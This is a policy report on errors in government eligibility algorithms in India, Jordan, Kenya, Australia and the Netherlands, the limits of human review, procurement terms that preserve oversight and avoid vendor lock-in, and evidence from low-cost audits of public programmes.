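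## Automated systems whose errors went unchecked

Since 2016, the southern Indian state of Telangana has used software called Samagra Vedika to check who qualifies for subsidised food and other benefits. The software combines records from as many as 30 government databases. Officials can check a claim from their desks, but a wrong match between two databases can make a family lose its subsidised food.

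### Telangana's cancelled ration cards

Officials used to decide ration-card applications by visiting families and inspecting their papers. A senior official in the state's IT department says this was opaque and led to corruption. A family can't hold a card if it owns a four-wheeled vehicle or a business, or if a member has a regular job. The Samagra Vedika software searches departments' databases for signs of these. Departments record names and addresses differently, so the software has to estimate whether two records belong to the same person. If a match is close enough, it tags the family as ineligible.

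The Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024) describes the case of Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad who peels garlic for a living. The state cancelled her family's card in 2016 and refused to renew it in 2021, because the software had matched her husband, a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. With help from a local non-profit, she traced the car's real owner. Officials accepted that the match was wrong but refused her again, wrongly claiming that her family earned too much.

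A stricter matching rule would have produced fewer errors like this one but missed more real car owners. David Nolan, a researcher at Amnesty International, argues that governments have a reason to choose the looser rule, because they need to find enough fraud to justify the system's cost.

Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million ration cards between 2014 and 2019 without giving notice. The Samagra Vedika software can't have caused all of these cancellations, since the state only began piloting it for food rations in 2016. The state said the software linked a vehicle or house to the wrong person in under 5% of cases, and that it had corrected most of those errors. But a 5% error rate across 1.86 million cancellations would affect 93,000 families.

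The errors became a public issue because an activist, SQ Masood, went to court. The state's high court dismissed the case because the COVID-19 lockdown had ended. In April 2022 the Supreme Court of India (2022) overruled it and told the state to carry out field checks on all of the roughly 1.9 million cancelled cards. The state received 491,899 applications for re-verification. By July it had processed 205,734 of them and approved 15,471, or 7.5%.

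The Pulitzer Center concludes that at least 7.5% of the cards had been wrongly cancelled, but the figure can't support that. The true rate could be lower, because only about a quarter of the affected families applied and they probably had stronger cases than the rest. It could also be higher, because some families never heard about the process and officials may have repeated their original mistakes, as they did with Bee. If the state had visited a random 1,000 of the cancelled households, it would have known the error rate to within about 1.6 percentage points, with far less work than processing 205,734 applications.

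In January 2024, when Bee was still waiting for her new card, South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* reported that the state was using the same software to decide who got one.

### Fingerprint checks in Jharkhand

In Jharkhand, in eastern India, shopkeepers were diverting subsidised grain from the same food programme, and the state couldn't put an inspector in every shop. It began requiring customers to prove their identity with a fingerprint, which a machine in the shop checked against Aadhaar, India's national biometric ID. This was ordinary automation rather than AI, but there is better evidence on it than on most AI systems because the state introduced it in a randomised trial covering 132 sub-districts and about 15 million people.

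Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) report in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* that corruption fell during the reforms, but that 1.5–2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to food at some point. The fingerprint check alone did not reduce theft, and it cut benefits by about 10% for people who had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card.

Theft fell after the state began using the machines' records to decide how much grain to send. If the records showed that a shop should have grain left over, officials deducted that amount from its next delivery. Many shops no longer had the grain, so they gave their customers less. The state dropped the deductions within months. Drèze, Khera and Somanchi have disputed the finding that this stage reduced theft. Muralidharan and the other researchers defend their finding in *Balancing corruption and exclusion*.

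Jharkhand had also been deleting the cards of what it called "ghost beneficiaries". The Wire reports that a sample survey by the researchers found that close to 88% of the deleted cards belonged to genuine households. This figure isn't directly comparable with Telangana's, because the survey checked whether families were real, whereas Telangana was checking whether they met the income and property rules. But Jharkhand's figure is more reliable, because the surveyors went looking for the families, while Telangana waited for them to apply.

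Shopkeepers and customers could see the problem as soon as the grain ran short, but the state could not tell from its transaction records how many people had gone without, because a person who never managed to buy grain left no record. In later work, Muralidharan and colleagues recommend a way for people to collect food when the machine fails, and suggest using biometrics to improve the service rather than mainly to save money.

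### Jordan's ranking of poor families

Jordan's government knows little about informal earnings, and its earlier benefit programmes reached only a minority of poor people. In 2019, with World Bank loans, it launched Takaful, a cash-transfer programme run by the National Aid Fund. The fund combines applicants' answers with data from 37 government agencies, removes families that don't meet the basic rules, then uses a formula with 57 indicators to rank the rest from poorest to least poor. It's unclear whether the formula uses machine learning.

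More than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places in the first half of 2022, so about 70% of them would have been refused even if the ranking had been perfect. Most refusals were therefore due to the budget, and errors in the ranking determined which families got the places.

Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) identifies the application form as one likely source of error. The fund rejected forms on which a family's expenses were much higher than its income, because an earlier check had found applicants declaring high expenses and no income. But poor families often spend more than they earn, by borrowing or getting help from relatives. A coffee-shop worker in Amman, for example, earned 250 dinars a month and spent about 460. The fund said expenses could exceed income by only 20%. Under that limit, he could declare no more than 300 dinars of expenses unless he overstated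 his income.

Ten applicants said they had entered false figures because the form rejected their true ones. Those who overstated their income could lower their chances, because when ranking applicants the fund used the declared income whenever it was higher than the formula's estimate.

Other errors came from the rules themselves. The formula counted only Jordanian members of a household, and Jordanian women generally can't pass their citizenship to their children. The fund therefore treated a Jordanian woman with a foreign husband and three children as living alone. It also treated high electricity use as a sign of wealth, although poor families often live in badly insulated flats with old appliances.

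Staff at registration centres and at the shops that helped people apply could see families changing their answers. Human Rights Watch learned of this by interviewing 70 people, 36 of whom had applied for Takaful. The interviews are good evidence of how the errors arose, but they were not a random sample, so they can't show how common the errors were. The World Bank called Takaful one of Jordan's most redistributive and cost-effective programmes. A simulation by its staff found that the ranking matched household poverty well, but it used survey data and so would not detect a problem with the application form.

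The fund made one change in response to complaints. It stopped using the formula to set payment amounts, which people had called arbitrary. It refused to publish the full list of indicators or their weights, saying that they changed constantly. It later gave outside researchers access to its administrative data for *Harnessing Administrative Data for Impact* (Janz and Nimeh, 2025). An earlier version of that study found that the payments raised school enrolment but did little for families' income and assets. The World Bank's *Jordan's National Aid Fund Cash Transfer Program* (2024) reports that the government has approved using the same registry for five more services, including health insurance.

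### Kenya's health insurance premiums

In October 2024 Kenya replaced its national health insurer with the Social Health Authority (SHA). Members pay 2.75% of their income, with a minimum of 300 shillings (about $2.30) a month. Employers deduct this from salaries, but about 83% of workers are in the informal economy and have no payslips. The SHA estimates these workers' incomes with a proxy means test, a formula that uses answers to questions about things like their roof, toilet and radio. This kind of formula did better than phone data in Bangladesh.

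The SHA used linear regression, a simple form of machine learning, to weight 43 such characteristics based on a government survey of about 17,000 households.

This method tends to overestimate the income of poor people, even when they answer honestly, because it pulls its predictions towards the average. The size of the effect depends on R², the share of the variation in consumption that the formula explains. If a group's true consumption is some distance below average, the formula will on average place it only R² times that distance below. (The distances are on a logarithmic scale, because that is what the formula predicts.)

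In a reconstruction of the formula, R² was 0.46 for rural households. Rural households that are 0.6 below average on the log scale have real consumption of e^(−0.6), or about 55% of the typical level, but the average prediction for them is e^(−0.6 × 0.46), or about 76%. Their premiums would be about 38% too high. The same effect makes premiums too low for rich households.

Lighthouse Reports' *A new AI system determines healthcare costs in Kenya*, the methodology for an investigation with Africa Uncensored and The Guardian, reconstructs the SHA's formula. The reporters fitted the formula to 80% of the survey households and tested it on the other 20%. It overestimated the consumption of 80% of the poorest households and underestimated that of more than 60% of the richest. The SHA had not disclosed its exact weights, so its own error rates may differ somewhat, but its method would still produce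 the same pattern.

The Elephant's *Hiding Behind AI* (2026) reports that IDinsight, a consultancy working on the tool, warned the government before the launch that the tool was "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". The survey had too few very poor households and predated several economic shocks. IDinsight suggested adjustments but would not guarantee that they would improve the model overall. When the reporters tested the adjusted version on the old survey, it put only 47% of low-income households in the right band, compared with 54% for the original.

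The designers also had to choose who would bear the errors. David Khaoya, a health economist who worked on an early version, told the reporters that the government prioritized charging rich households correctly, even if this meant overcharging poor ones. He reasoned that a rich person who paid too little would never complain, but a poor person who paid too much could appeal. Poor households therefore depended on appeals to correct overcharges. In Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026), Florence Atieno, who had struggled to pay her premium while pregnant, says that the automated appeal line turned her down without giving a reason.

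The reporters had asked for the formula in August 2025 under Kenya's access-to-information law. The SHA ignored them until the Ombudsman ordered it to respond. Once the reporters had the list of characteristics and the survey, they were able to run a test that any statistics office could have run before the launch.

The SHA replied that it had assessed 92% of informal households at 850 shillings a month or less (Nyambura, 2026, *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums*). This doesn't answer the criticism, because the 92% would include a family that should pay 300 shillings but is billed 800. To show that its premiums were fair, the SHA would need to measure the real consumption of a sample of the households it assessed.

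Only 4.78 million of 16.81 million principal members were active contributors in March 2026, according to official figures in AllAfrica's *What Does It Mean to Be 'On SHA'?* (2026). The principal members include 4.2 million in the formal sector, whose employers deduct the money. If nearly all of them were paying, only about 600,000 of the 12.6 million informal members were, or roughly 5%. A tool meant to collect money from informal workers is therefore collecting it from very few of them. The 5% figure doesn't measure the formula's errors, because some people may be unwilling to pay even a fair premium.

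The SHA has promised to keep refining the tool and was still using it in November 2026. In July, President Ruto had announced plans to drop a means test for university funding. AllAfrica's *Khalwale Urges Ruto to Scrap SHA, Restore NHIF After University Funding U-Turn* (2026) reports a senator's call for the same reversal on health insurance.

### Why human review misses errors

Rules on government AI often rely on an official to catch mistakes like these. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviewed 41 policies that call for such review. Some forbid fully automated decisions, others say officials must be free to overrule the software, and others require their involvement to be "meaningful". Green found little evidence that people can do what these policies require. People often follow the software's bad advice and override its good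 advice, and explanations of how it reached its answer don't reliably help.

Green also argues that such policies can do harm by making a faulty system look safe and shifting blame to the official who failed to correct it. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed human review works before relying on it. The burden of proof belongs with the agency, though a small agency would need a cheap way to meet it.

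Telangana had human review from the start, with rules that required field checks and let officials reject the software's answer. But officials had to supply reasons and evidence to reject the answer, and none to accept it. An official therefore took less personal risk in wrongly taking food away from a widow, which could be blamed on the computer, than in wrongly letting a car owner keep a card, for which the official would have signed the explanation.

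Officials also need information that the software doesn't have. A visit to Bee's home, where 13 people shared three rooms, would have given an official good reason to doubt the match, but she says nobody came.

Visits take time that these agencies lack. After the Supreme Court's order, Telangana processed more than 2,000 applications a day, counting weekends. Whether officials could make careful visits at that rate depends on how many of them took part. An official with 200 files to approve in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, which is barely enough to read a file and too little to telephone an employer.

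Better training may not be enough to ensure that people catch an AI's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from a language model. One group received correct advice on every case, but the researchers had inserted errors into the other group's advice on three cases.

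Doctors who received only correct advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some wrong advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether wrong advice was worse than no advice. It was also small, and the doctors had no patient to examine again. Even so, many of these trained professionals failed to notice wrong advice that they were free to ignore.

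At Penda Health in Kenya, clinicians made the opposite mistake and disregarded warnings that were mostly sound. The two trials suggest that the difficulty is knowing when to trust the software, so telling officials to be more sceptical could just make them reject more good advice.

An agency can test its own reviewers much as the Pakistani trial did. It could put 100 closed files with known wrong refusals into the reviewers' normal queue and count how many they catch, without letting the results affect any claimant. If they caught only 20, the agency would know it could not rely on human review to protect people. It could then give reviewers fewer files, send them to visit claimants, or require them to explain their decisions when they agree with the software.

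### Australia and the Netherlands

Wealthy states have made similar mistakes. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's "Robodebt" scheme compared people's reported income with their tax records to find those who had been overpaid benefits. Benefits depended on fortnightly income, but the tax office had annual totals, so the scheme often spread a person's income evenly over the year.

Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights. Averaging that income over the year would make it look as if they had earned A$1,000 in each of those fortnights and hidden it. They would then have to disprove the resulting debt, often with payslips from years before.

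A shortage of lawyers or watchdogs doesn't explain this. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that this kind of averaging would need a change in the law. From 2017, tribunal members repeatedly ruled against debts based on it, but the department didn't appeal, so the rulings set no public precedent and the scheme continued.

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud. It used a self-learning model to select claims for inspection, and one of the risk factors was whether the applicant was Dutch. Officials then demanded the return of a whole year's benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, over a missing document or a small unpaid contribution. The highest administrative court upheld this harsh reading of the law for years, until 2019. A more accurate algorithm would therefore have fixed only part of the problem, because the parents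 it selected would still have faced severe penalties for small errors.

These two countries did better at establishing what had happened and paying for some of the damage. In 2019 an Australian court declared a debt based on averaging unlawful. The government then agreed to refund or cancel debts affecting about 433,000 people, whom it could identify from its own records. It paid A$112 million in compensation under a first settlement and agreed to a further A$475 million in 2025. A royal commission with powers to compel evidence published a detailed account in 2023.

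The Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal in January 2021, after a parliamentary inquiry. It offered at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, though many waited years for a decision. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million over its use of nationality data. The national audit office then examined nine other government algorithms and found that six did not meet basic requirements.

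India's Supreme Court also acted against a government, so courts in poorer countries can intervene. The cases differed more in what followed, as Telangana had a list of the cards it had cancelled but relied on families to apply for re-verification. In November 2023, a high court ruled that Maher Bee, another woman the software had wrongly tagged as a car owner, was eligible for a card, but she had to wait until the state next issued them. Without one, her family had been paying 10 rupees for a kilogram of rice instead of 3.

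### Failures that nobody exposed

The public knows about these systems because someone put unusual effort into investigating them. Reporters spent more than ten months on Kenya's formula, and Jharkhand's trial needed the state's cooperation. A lawsuit revealed how Buenos Aires was using facial recognition. In 2020, an audit of a Latin American child-welfare model found that it mainly detected poverty, but nobody released the report, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard still can't name the country.

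The known cases therefore can't show what share of government systems fail. They leave out failures that stay hidden. They also leave out systems that work well, because reporters rarely investigate those at length.

A government could estimate the share by listing its systems and testing a random selection, including some that nobody has complained about. If it tested twenty and all passed, it could be 95% confident that no more than about 14% of its systems would fail the same test.

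## Controlling AI through purchasing and contracts

To test a system, a government needs its decisions, logs and settings. If a private supplier holds these, the government's access depends largely on the contract. A ministry can write access into a contract without waiting for an AI law or a new regulator, but access helps only if the ministry uses it or lets others use it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that Amnesty International tried to audit Telangana's Samagra Vedika software but could not get access, and published its method and human-rights findings instead.

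A public buyer has the most bargaining power just before it signs a contract, because several suppliers may want the work and no public service depends on any of them yet. After signing, staff learn one product, engineers connect it to other systems, and records of past decisions build up in the supplier's format. This can lead to vendor lock-in, where the buyer depends on one supplier because leaving would cost too much or lose too much data.

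Suppose switching from one AI supplier to a rival would cost an agency $150,000 in retraining, new connections and converted records. Over a three-year contract, the current supplier could charge up to $50,000 a year more than the rival before switching saved the agency money. If good contract terms had kept the switching cost to $30,000, the supplier could charge only $10,000 a year more. This lock-in also weakens oversight, because an agency that finds too many errors can't credibly threaten to leave.

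### Choosing a supplier before the tender

The World Bank warns that lock-in can begin before a government signs a contract. During a free pilot or a donor-funded project, a system accumulates the logs, settings and connections that make it useful. The purchasing office is not involved at this stage, so by the time the government holds a tender, it has in effect already chosen the supplier.

This can happen in rich countries too. In August 2025, the US government's central buying agency announced that Anthropic would offer its Claude models to all three branches of the federal government for $1 (GSA, 2025). As the offer neared its end in October 2026, the US health department planned to keep using Claude through a contract with no competing bids (Bruce, 2026, *HHS plans no-bid enterprise AI deal with Anthropic*). The department may have thought Claude was the best product, but no rival would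 have had the chance to offer a better price.

Rwanda signed a three-year memorandum with Anthropic in February 2026. It covers health, education and the public sector, and gives government developers training, Claude tools and free credits. In *Anthropic is Becoming the Backbone of Rwanda’s Government. But Who is Accountable?*, Sofi (2026) expects real benefits but points out that the memorandum is non-binding, while the dependence it creates may last. Sofi asks who would answer to Rwanda if Anthropic retired a model or changed its prices. The memorandum may address this, but its details are not public. In *Without an Exit Plan, AI Partnerships Risk Becoming the New Tied Aid*, George (2026) makes the narrower criticism that the public announcement doesn't cover data handling, prices after the credits run out, or exit rights.

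With free systems, the government also has no payment to withhold if they work badly. Some AI arrives without any deal. In a foreword to the index by Adams and colleagues, Robert Opp of the UN Development Programme describes adoption as building up through many small choices about software and suppliers. An update to an office package may add AI that nobody in the ministry asked for. None of the 12 low-income governments in the World Bank's survey had an enterprise licence for generative AI, so officials there who use chatbots at work probably do so on terms their government never negotiated.

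The World Bank therefore wants purchasing rules to cover pilots and donations as well. A two-page agreement could do much of this by setting an end date, giving the state the logs, and requiring an open tender before wider use.

### Buying only what an agency can govern

The World Bank's main rule is that an agency should procure only what it can govern. The Bank distinguishes between adopting a finished tool, adapting an existing model to government data, and "advancing" AI by building a complex model from scratch.

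| Agency's starting point | Adopt | Adapt | Advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early: partly on paper, weak oversight | Start here | Targeted pilots only | Not recommended |
| Connected: working digital systems, some oversight | Feasible | Start here | Rarely, with a strong case |
| Advanced: broad skills, well-governed data, strong controls | Feasible | Default for many high-value uses | Only for selected strategic needs |

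The World Bank applies the table to agencies rather than whole countries, so a tax authority might belong in the second row and a welfare ministry in the first. The table reflects the judgement of the World Bank's team, not a comparison of agencies that followed it with agencies that didn't. Still, its advice against building from scratch is credible. Even Singapore, which set out to train its own models for Southeast Asian languages, switched to customising open models as they improved.

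The table is less useful for judging how much harm a system can do. Kenya's formula for health insurance premiums was technically simple but still overcharged poor families. An agency in the first row could safely buy a translation tool for internal memos, but it should be much more careful with a finished product that decides who gets food.

The World Bank wants an agency to have people with three abilities before any system goes live. The first is turning users' needs into requirements that a supplier must meet. The second is judging the system's outputs, which an experienced caseworker could do for a benefits system. The third is understanding how the model, data and interface connect, because a system is easier to leave if its parts can be separated. Adapting a model also takes data engineers and people who can integrate systems. None of this work requires researchers who can train a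 frontier model, and a ministry could rarely afford them.

These people need to stay after the launch, because contractors take their knowledge with them when they leave. This is one reason the World Bank recommends a permanent team with standing funds. It also recommends smaller contracts, and cites practitioners who believe that governments could get 85% of the functions they need for 10% of the usual cost by starting small. Those figures are a rule of thumb, not a measurement, but an agency that can't fund a second year of testing should probably buy something smaller.

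### Terms that make later oversight possible

A contract can't make an agency competent, but it can prevent the supplier from blocking a competent one.

| Term | What it permits | What the agency still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Access for auditors | Outsiders can examine the system, its data and its documentation | An auditor, and a willingness to let one in |
| Local testing before payment | The agency can reject a system that fails on its own cases | Cases with known correct answers |
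| Logs owned by the state | Staff can sample decisions, trace errors and reopen cases | Storage, and someone to read the logs |
| Data portability | A new supplier can take over records, settings and past corrections | A standard format and a trial export |
| Notice of model changes | The agency can repeat its tests before an update affects people | Time to test, and a right to delay the update |
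| Exit rights | The agency can end the contract on known terms and hold a new tender | A replacement system or staff to take over |

Local testing before payment may be the most useful contract term for a weak agency, because the supplier has to prove that the system works to get paid. Surat's pollution board had a similar advantage when it held factories' deposits. *Is Anthropic building Rwanda’s AI future — or its dependence?* (Harris, 2026) reports that Nigeria used such a term to fend off a lawsuit by a software company, European Dynamics, over a stalled digital project. Nigeria argued that the contract counted the work as delivered only after a successful user acceptance test. The case concerned ordinary digital infrastructure, but a ministry could use the same clause for AI.

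The test can be small. Suppose a contract allows a 5% error rate. The agency picks 300 closed files at random, has experienced officers decide them again, and pays only if the system gets 22 or fewer wrong. A system with a true error rate of 5% would fail about 3% of the time, and one with an error rate of 10% would pass about 7% of the time. If each officer decides 20 files a day, the work would take 15 officer-days. The agency could run the same files again after each update with little extra work, as long as the supplier never learned the correct answers.

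Logs and portability matter most when a system or supplier fails. An agency that owns its logs can find everyone affected by a faulty rule, as Australia could when it refunded people caught up in Robodebt. The World Bank says the government should also own the settings, manuals and staff corrections, because otherwise a new supplier has to start from nothing.

Exit rights are the easiest contract term to overestimate, because an agency as short of caseworkers as Brazil's INSS could hardly leave a contract without a replacement system ready.

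### Chile's directive and Brazil's practice

Chile has tried this kind of control for longer than most countries. Its Ethical Algorithms project began with public purchasing, after the state's purchasing agency, ChileCompra, joined in 2020. The Inter-American Development Bank's innovation lab helped fund the project, according to Índice Latam's *Ethical Algorithms*.

GobLab, a public innovation laboratory at Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez, led the project, which had two pilot tenders in 2021, one for the public health insurer, FONASA, and one for the public defender's office. Besides contract clauses, the method described in GobLab UAI (2021) included a team from several disciplines that would follow how the agency and the company carried out the contract, evaluate the system's ethics before the pilot, and help plan the field trial. ChileCompra published standard tender terms with ethical requirements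 in January 2023.

Directive No. 44, which ChileCompra updated in March 2026, offers this approach to every public buyer. It recommends ethical, legal and technical assessments before a tender, and proposes contract clauses on algorithmic audits, data protection and security. But it is non-binding, and the OECD's *Public Procurement Directive No. 44/2026 for Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2026) describes its results as "primarily expected". The pilots show that Chilean agencies can run tenders with ethical requirements, but there is so far no published count of the contracts that use the directive's clauses or of the audits that have followed. ChileCompra runs the online market where agencies post their tenders, so it could count those contracts with fairly little effort.

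Some agencies that took part in pilots were still not fully open about their systems. In June 2026, Radio Nuevo Mundo's *CPLT detecta brechas de información en sistemas automatizados y semiautomatizados del Estado* reported that Chile's transparency council had asked public bodies for information about their automated systems. FONASA and the social security institute, which ran a later pilot, were among five that did not supply everything it asked for. The gaps may have had nothing to do with the agencies' suppliers, but they are a reason to check how agencies use a good contract.

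There is even less public evidence on what Brazilian agencies put in their AI contracts. Brazil has related strengths in its auditors, who screen tenders with ALICE, and its in-house digital teams, which run gov.br, a platform with more than 4,000 public services. In-house teams reduce dependence on suppliers, but they aren't evidence that agencies demand audit or exit rights when they buy AI. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that less than half a percent of Brazil's $4.25 billion AI plan goes to oversight and governance, or at most about $21 million through 2028. Auditors already use ALICE to look for suspicious clauses, so they could perhaps adapt it to flag AI tenders with no provision for testing or logs.

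### Can a weak buyer insist on terms?

Régis and colleagues argue that many governments, especially small ones, lack the leverage to negotiate audit rights or prevent lock-in. This is a serious problem when a small ministry buys directly from a global AI company, which can offer its standard terms and lose little if the ministry declines. It is less serious when a local firm builds a service on someone else's model. The ministry may be that firm's biggest customer, and can require the firm to store the logs, pass an acceptance test and keep the model replaceable. If the ministry runs an open model itself, the model can't change without the ministry's knowledge, but someone has to maintain it.

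Strict terms may also deter bidders or raise prices. World Privacy Forum (2024) describes officials at Chile's social security regulator trying to balance cost and competition against legal and ethical concerns. Chile's pilots did attract bidders, and 20 companies took part, according to *Presentación Congreso Ley IA* (2023), a presentation to Congress. This is mildly reassuring, but the figure doesn't show how many companies stayed away, and firms may accept conditions in a prominent pilot that they would refuse in routine work.

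Agencies can reserve the strictest contract terms for the systems that can do the most harm. The World Bank says that systems for identity checks, eligibility decisions and security must stay easy to replace, but it is less strict about drafting tools. Rwanda's purchasing scheme lets firms keep the intellectual property in what they build, which could make them more willing to accept other demands.

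The hardest objection to answer is that purchasing offices are themselves weak. A ministry could paste Chile's clauses into a contract and never use them, which would be one more case of isomorphic mimicry. Model clauses save time on drafting but not on auditing. An audit right has no effect until somebody exercises it, so a weak office should prefer terms that apply unless somebody waives them, such as payment after a test, a fixed end date, and a monthly copy of the logs.

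### Pooled purchasing and subsidised access

Small governments could get better terms by buying together. Régis and colleagues propose alliances modelled on joint vaccine negotiations, so that a clause a company calls "non-standard" for a single buyer becomes normal when ten governments ask for it. The World Bank makes a similar proposal, citing Gavi, which pools poorer countries' demand for vaccines. The Bank also suggests that governments commit in advance to buying AI tools that meet shared standards, which would give suppliers a reason to build them.

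Large buyers get better prices. Under a deal from October 2026, US federal, state, local, tribal and territorial governments can buy Claude at a 40% discount through one central agreement. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic gives US governments 40% off Claude in a new GSA deal*, reports an estimated saving of $1 billion. But a company can grant a discount more easily than it can give auditors access, and a group of small states would spend far less.

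Vaccines are also easier to buy jointly than benefits software, because a dose works in much the same way in every country while eligibility rules differ. Governments could more realistically share standard contract terms and jointly buy common components, such as speech recognition for a language spoken in several countries. Each government would still have to test the component on its own cases. If they all chose the same supplier without exit rights, they would all be locked in to it.

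States can also get cheaper AI through companies and donors. In May 2026, Anthropic and the Gates Foundation committed $200 million over four years to programmes in health, education and economic mobility, in the US and abroad. Anthropic's half is Claude credits and technical support, while the foundation provides grants and expertise. Anthropic says the largest part will go towards health in low- and middle-income countries, including helping ministries use data to deploy staff, manage supplies and detect outbreaks.

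The partnership also plans to release public datasets and performance tests, including data to improve AI in African languages. These could help governments that don't use the credits. Janet Zhou, a Gates Foundation director, told Reuters that the focus on public goods came partly from governments' fears of "proprietary lock-in", as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Forms $200 Million Partnership With the Gates Foundation*.

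George worries that credits for a single supplier could become a new form of tied aid, which recipients had to spend on the donor country's goods. OECD estimates suggest that such conditions raised project costs by 15 to 30%. The comparison is imperfect, since a ministry with Claude credits can still buy another model. But switching may be expensive if its staff, records and routines have adapted to Claude by the time the credits run out. The subsidy may not last, either. Vota (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO Is Digital Dependency Disguised as Funding* that nothing in Anthropic's filings obliges anyone to spend money in a low-income country.

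It is too early to know how much dependence the partnership will create. The shared tests could reduce that dependence, because a ministry could run them on rival models before its credits expire and find out whether a cheaper one would do. To have a real choice between models, the ministry would need to own its logs from the first day and to have budgeted for the full price. Funders could make these terms and independent evaluation conditions of their support.

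## Low-cost audits tested in other public programmes

A contract can give a ministry access to an AI system's logs and the right to audit it, but someone still has to do the auditing, often with very little money. Economists have tested cheap ways of checking public programmes in several countries with weak administrations. None of these programmes used AI, but the studies are useful because most of the researchers measured what had happened instead of relying on officials' reports.

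### Audits that officials expected

In 2003, 608 villages on the Indonesian island of Java were about to surface dirt roads with sand, rock and gravel. A national programme gave each village a grant, typically about $8,800, and the government's audit agency checked about 4% of the projects. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) describes an experiment that guaranteed an audit in 283 of the villages, in subdistricts chosen at random. Those villages were told before building began, and the auditors came as promised and read out their findings at an open village meeting.

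Olken measured theft independently of the auditors. Engineers dug ten small holes in each road to estimate how much material it contained, and surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. The team also built four short test roads to learn how much sand and rock is normally lost without theft. The missing share of reported road spending was 27.7% in villages without the extra audits and 19.2% in audited villages.

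Each audit cost $335 and reduced theft by an estimated $468. That margin is thin, and the 95% confidence interval for the reduction in theft on the roads alone runs from roughly zero to 17 percentage points. A broader measure that included culverts and retaining walls gave a similar but more precise estimate. Olken's fuller calculation, which adds the value of longer-lasting roads and counts the officials' lost takings as a cost, gives a net benefit of about $245 per village.

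The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than the audit itself. Some villages were also audited during construction, but they did no better than those audited only afterwards. The auditors found problems in 90% of villages, mostly with paperwork such as missing receipts, and almost never had enough evidence to prosecute. The audits had the largest effect where the village head faced re-election within two years.

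Officials also found ways to benefit that the auditors weren't checking. Audits made the project head's relatives 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road.

Brazil has used the same threat on a much larger scale. In 2003 the CGU, the federal internal auditor, began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) counts 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities by February 2015. The chance of an audit in any one lottery was about 1.3%, but over a mayor's four-year term it ranged from 8.6% to 26.4%, depending on the state. Ten to fifteen auditors spent one or two weeks in each place, or 50 to 150 person-days, not counting the time to write the report. The CGU put the reports online and sent them to prosecutors, the police and the local legislature.

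Some municipalities were drawn in more than one lottery, and Avis and colleagues compared them with places having their first audit. The previously audited municipalities had 7.9% fewer corrupt acts. This count includes only the acts auditors found, so mayors may have become better at hiding them. Avis and colleagues looked for signs of this, such as a switch from embezzlement to inflated invoices, and found none. Even so, the evidence from Java is firmer, because the engineers measured the materials in the road.

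The threat of an audit can reduce waste and corruption even when the audit isn't certain. Avis and colleagues cite an experiment by Zamboni and Litschig, in which the CGU told 120 municipalities in 2009 that it would audit 30 of them a year later. The share of local purchases that involved waste or corruption fell by about 20%. An agency that can check only a quarter of its offices may therefore get a good part of the benefit of checking them all.

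### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Java and Brazil used government auditors. In Gujarat, engineering colleges audit the most polluting factories and private firms audit a second, slightly less polluting group. Under a scheme that the state's high court set up in 1996, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors needed certificates, could serve a factory for only three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. Even so, factories and auditors told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), less than it cost to take the measurements.

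Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement on 473 plants over two years (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They assigned auditors at random to about half of the plants and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' readings earned more.

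Under the old system, auditors reported roughly 85% of readings as within the legal limit, while the repeat measurements showed that the true share was 56%. The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported more honestly under the new one, so a better choice of firms can't explain the result. Plants also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants cut the most, probably because the pollution board reserved its harshest penalties for them.

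The reform nearly doubled the fee per audit, from the 24,000 rupees or so that plants reported paying under the old system to about $900, before the cost of the re-checks. Much of the increase paid for measurements that some auditors had previously skipped. The researchers raised the money for the central fund, so a government copying the reform would need to finance it through a levy on factories or from its own budget.

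Duflo and colleagues tested the parts of the reform together, so they can't say how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. For example, without re-checks, an auditor could keep a higher fee and still take a bribe. They found some evidence that paying for accuracy helped, but it comes from comparing the two years, not from random assignment.

### Asking the people a programme serves

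Beneficiaries often know whether a programme has failed them, and asking them can cost very little. The results of doing so have been mixed.

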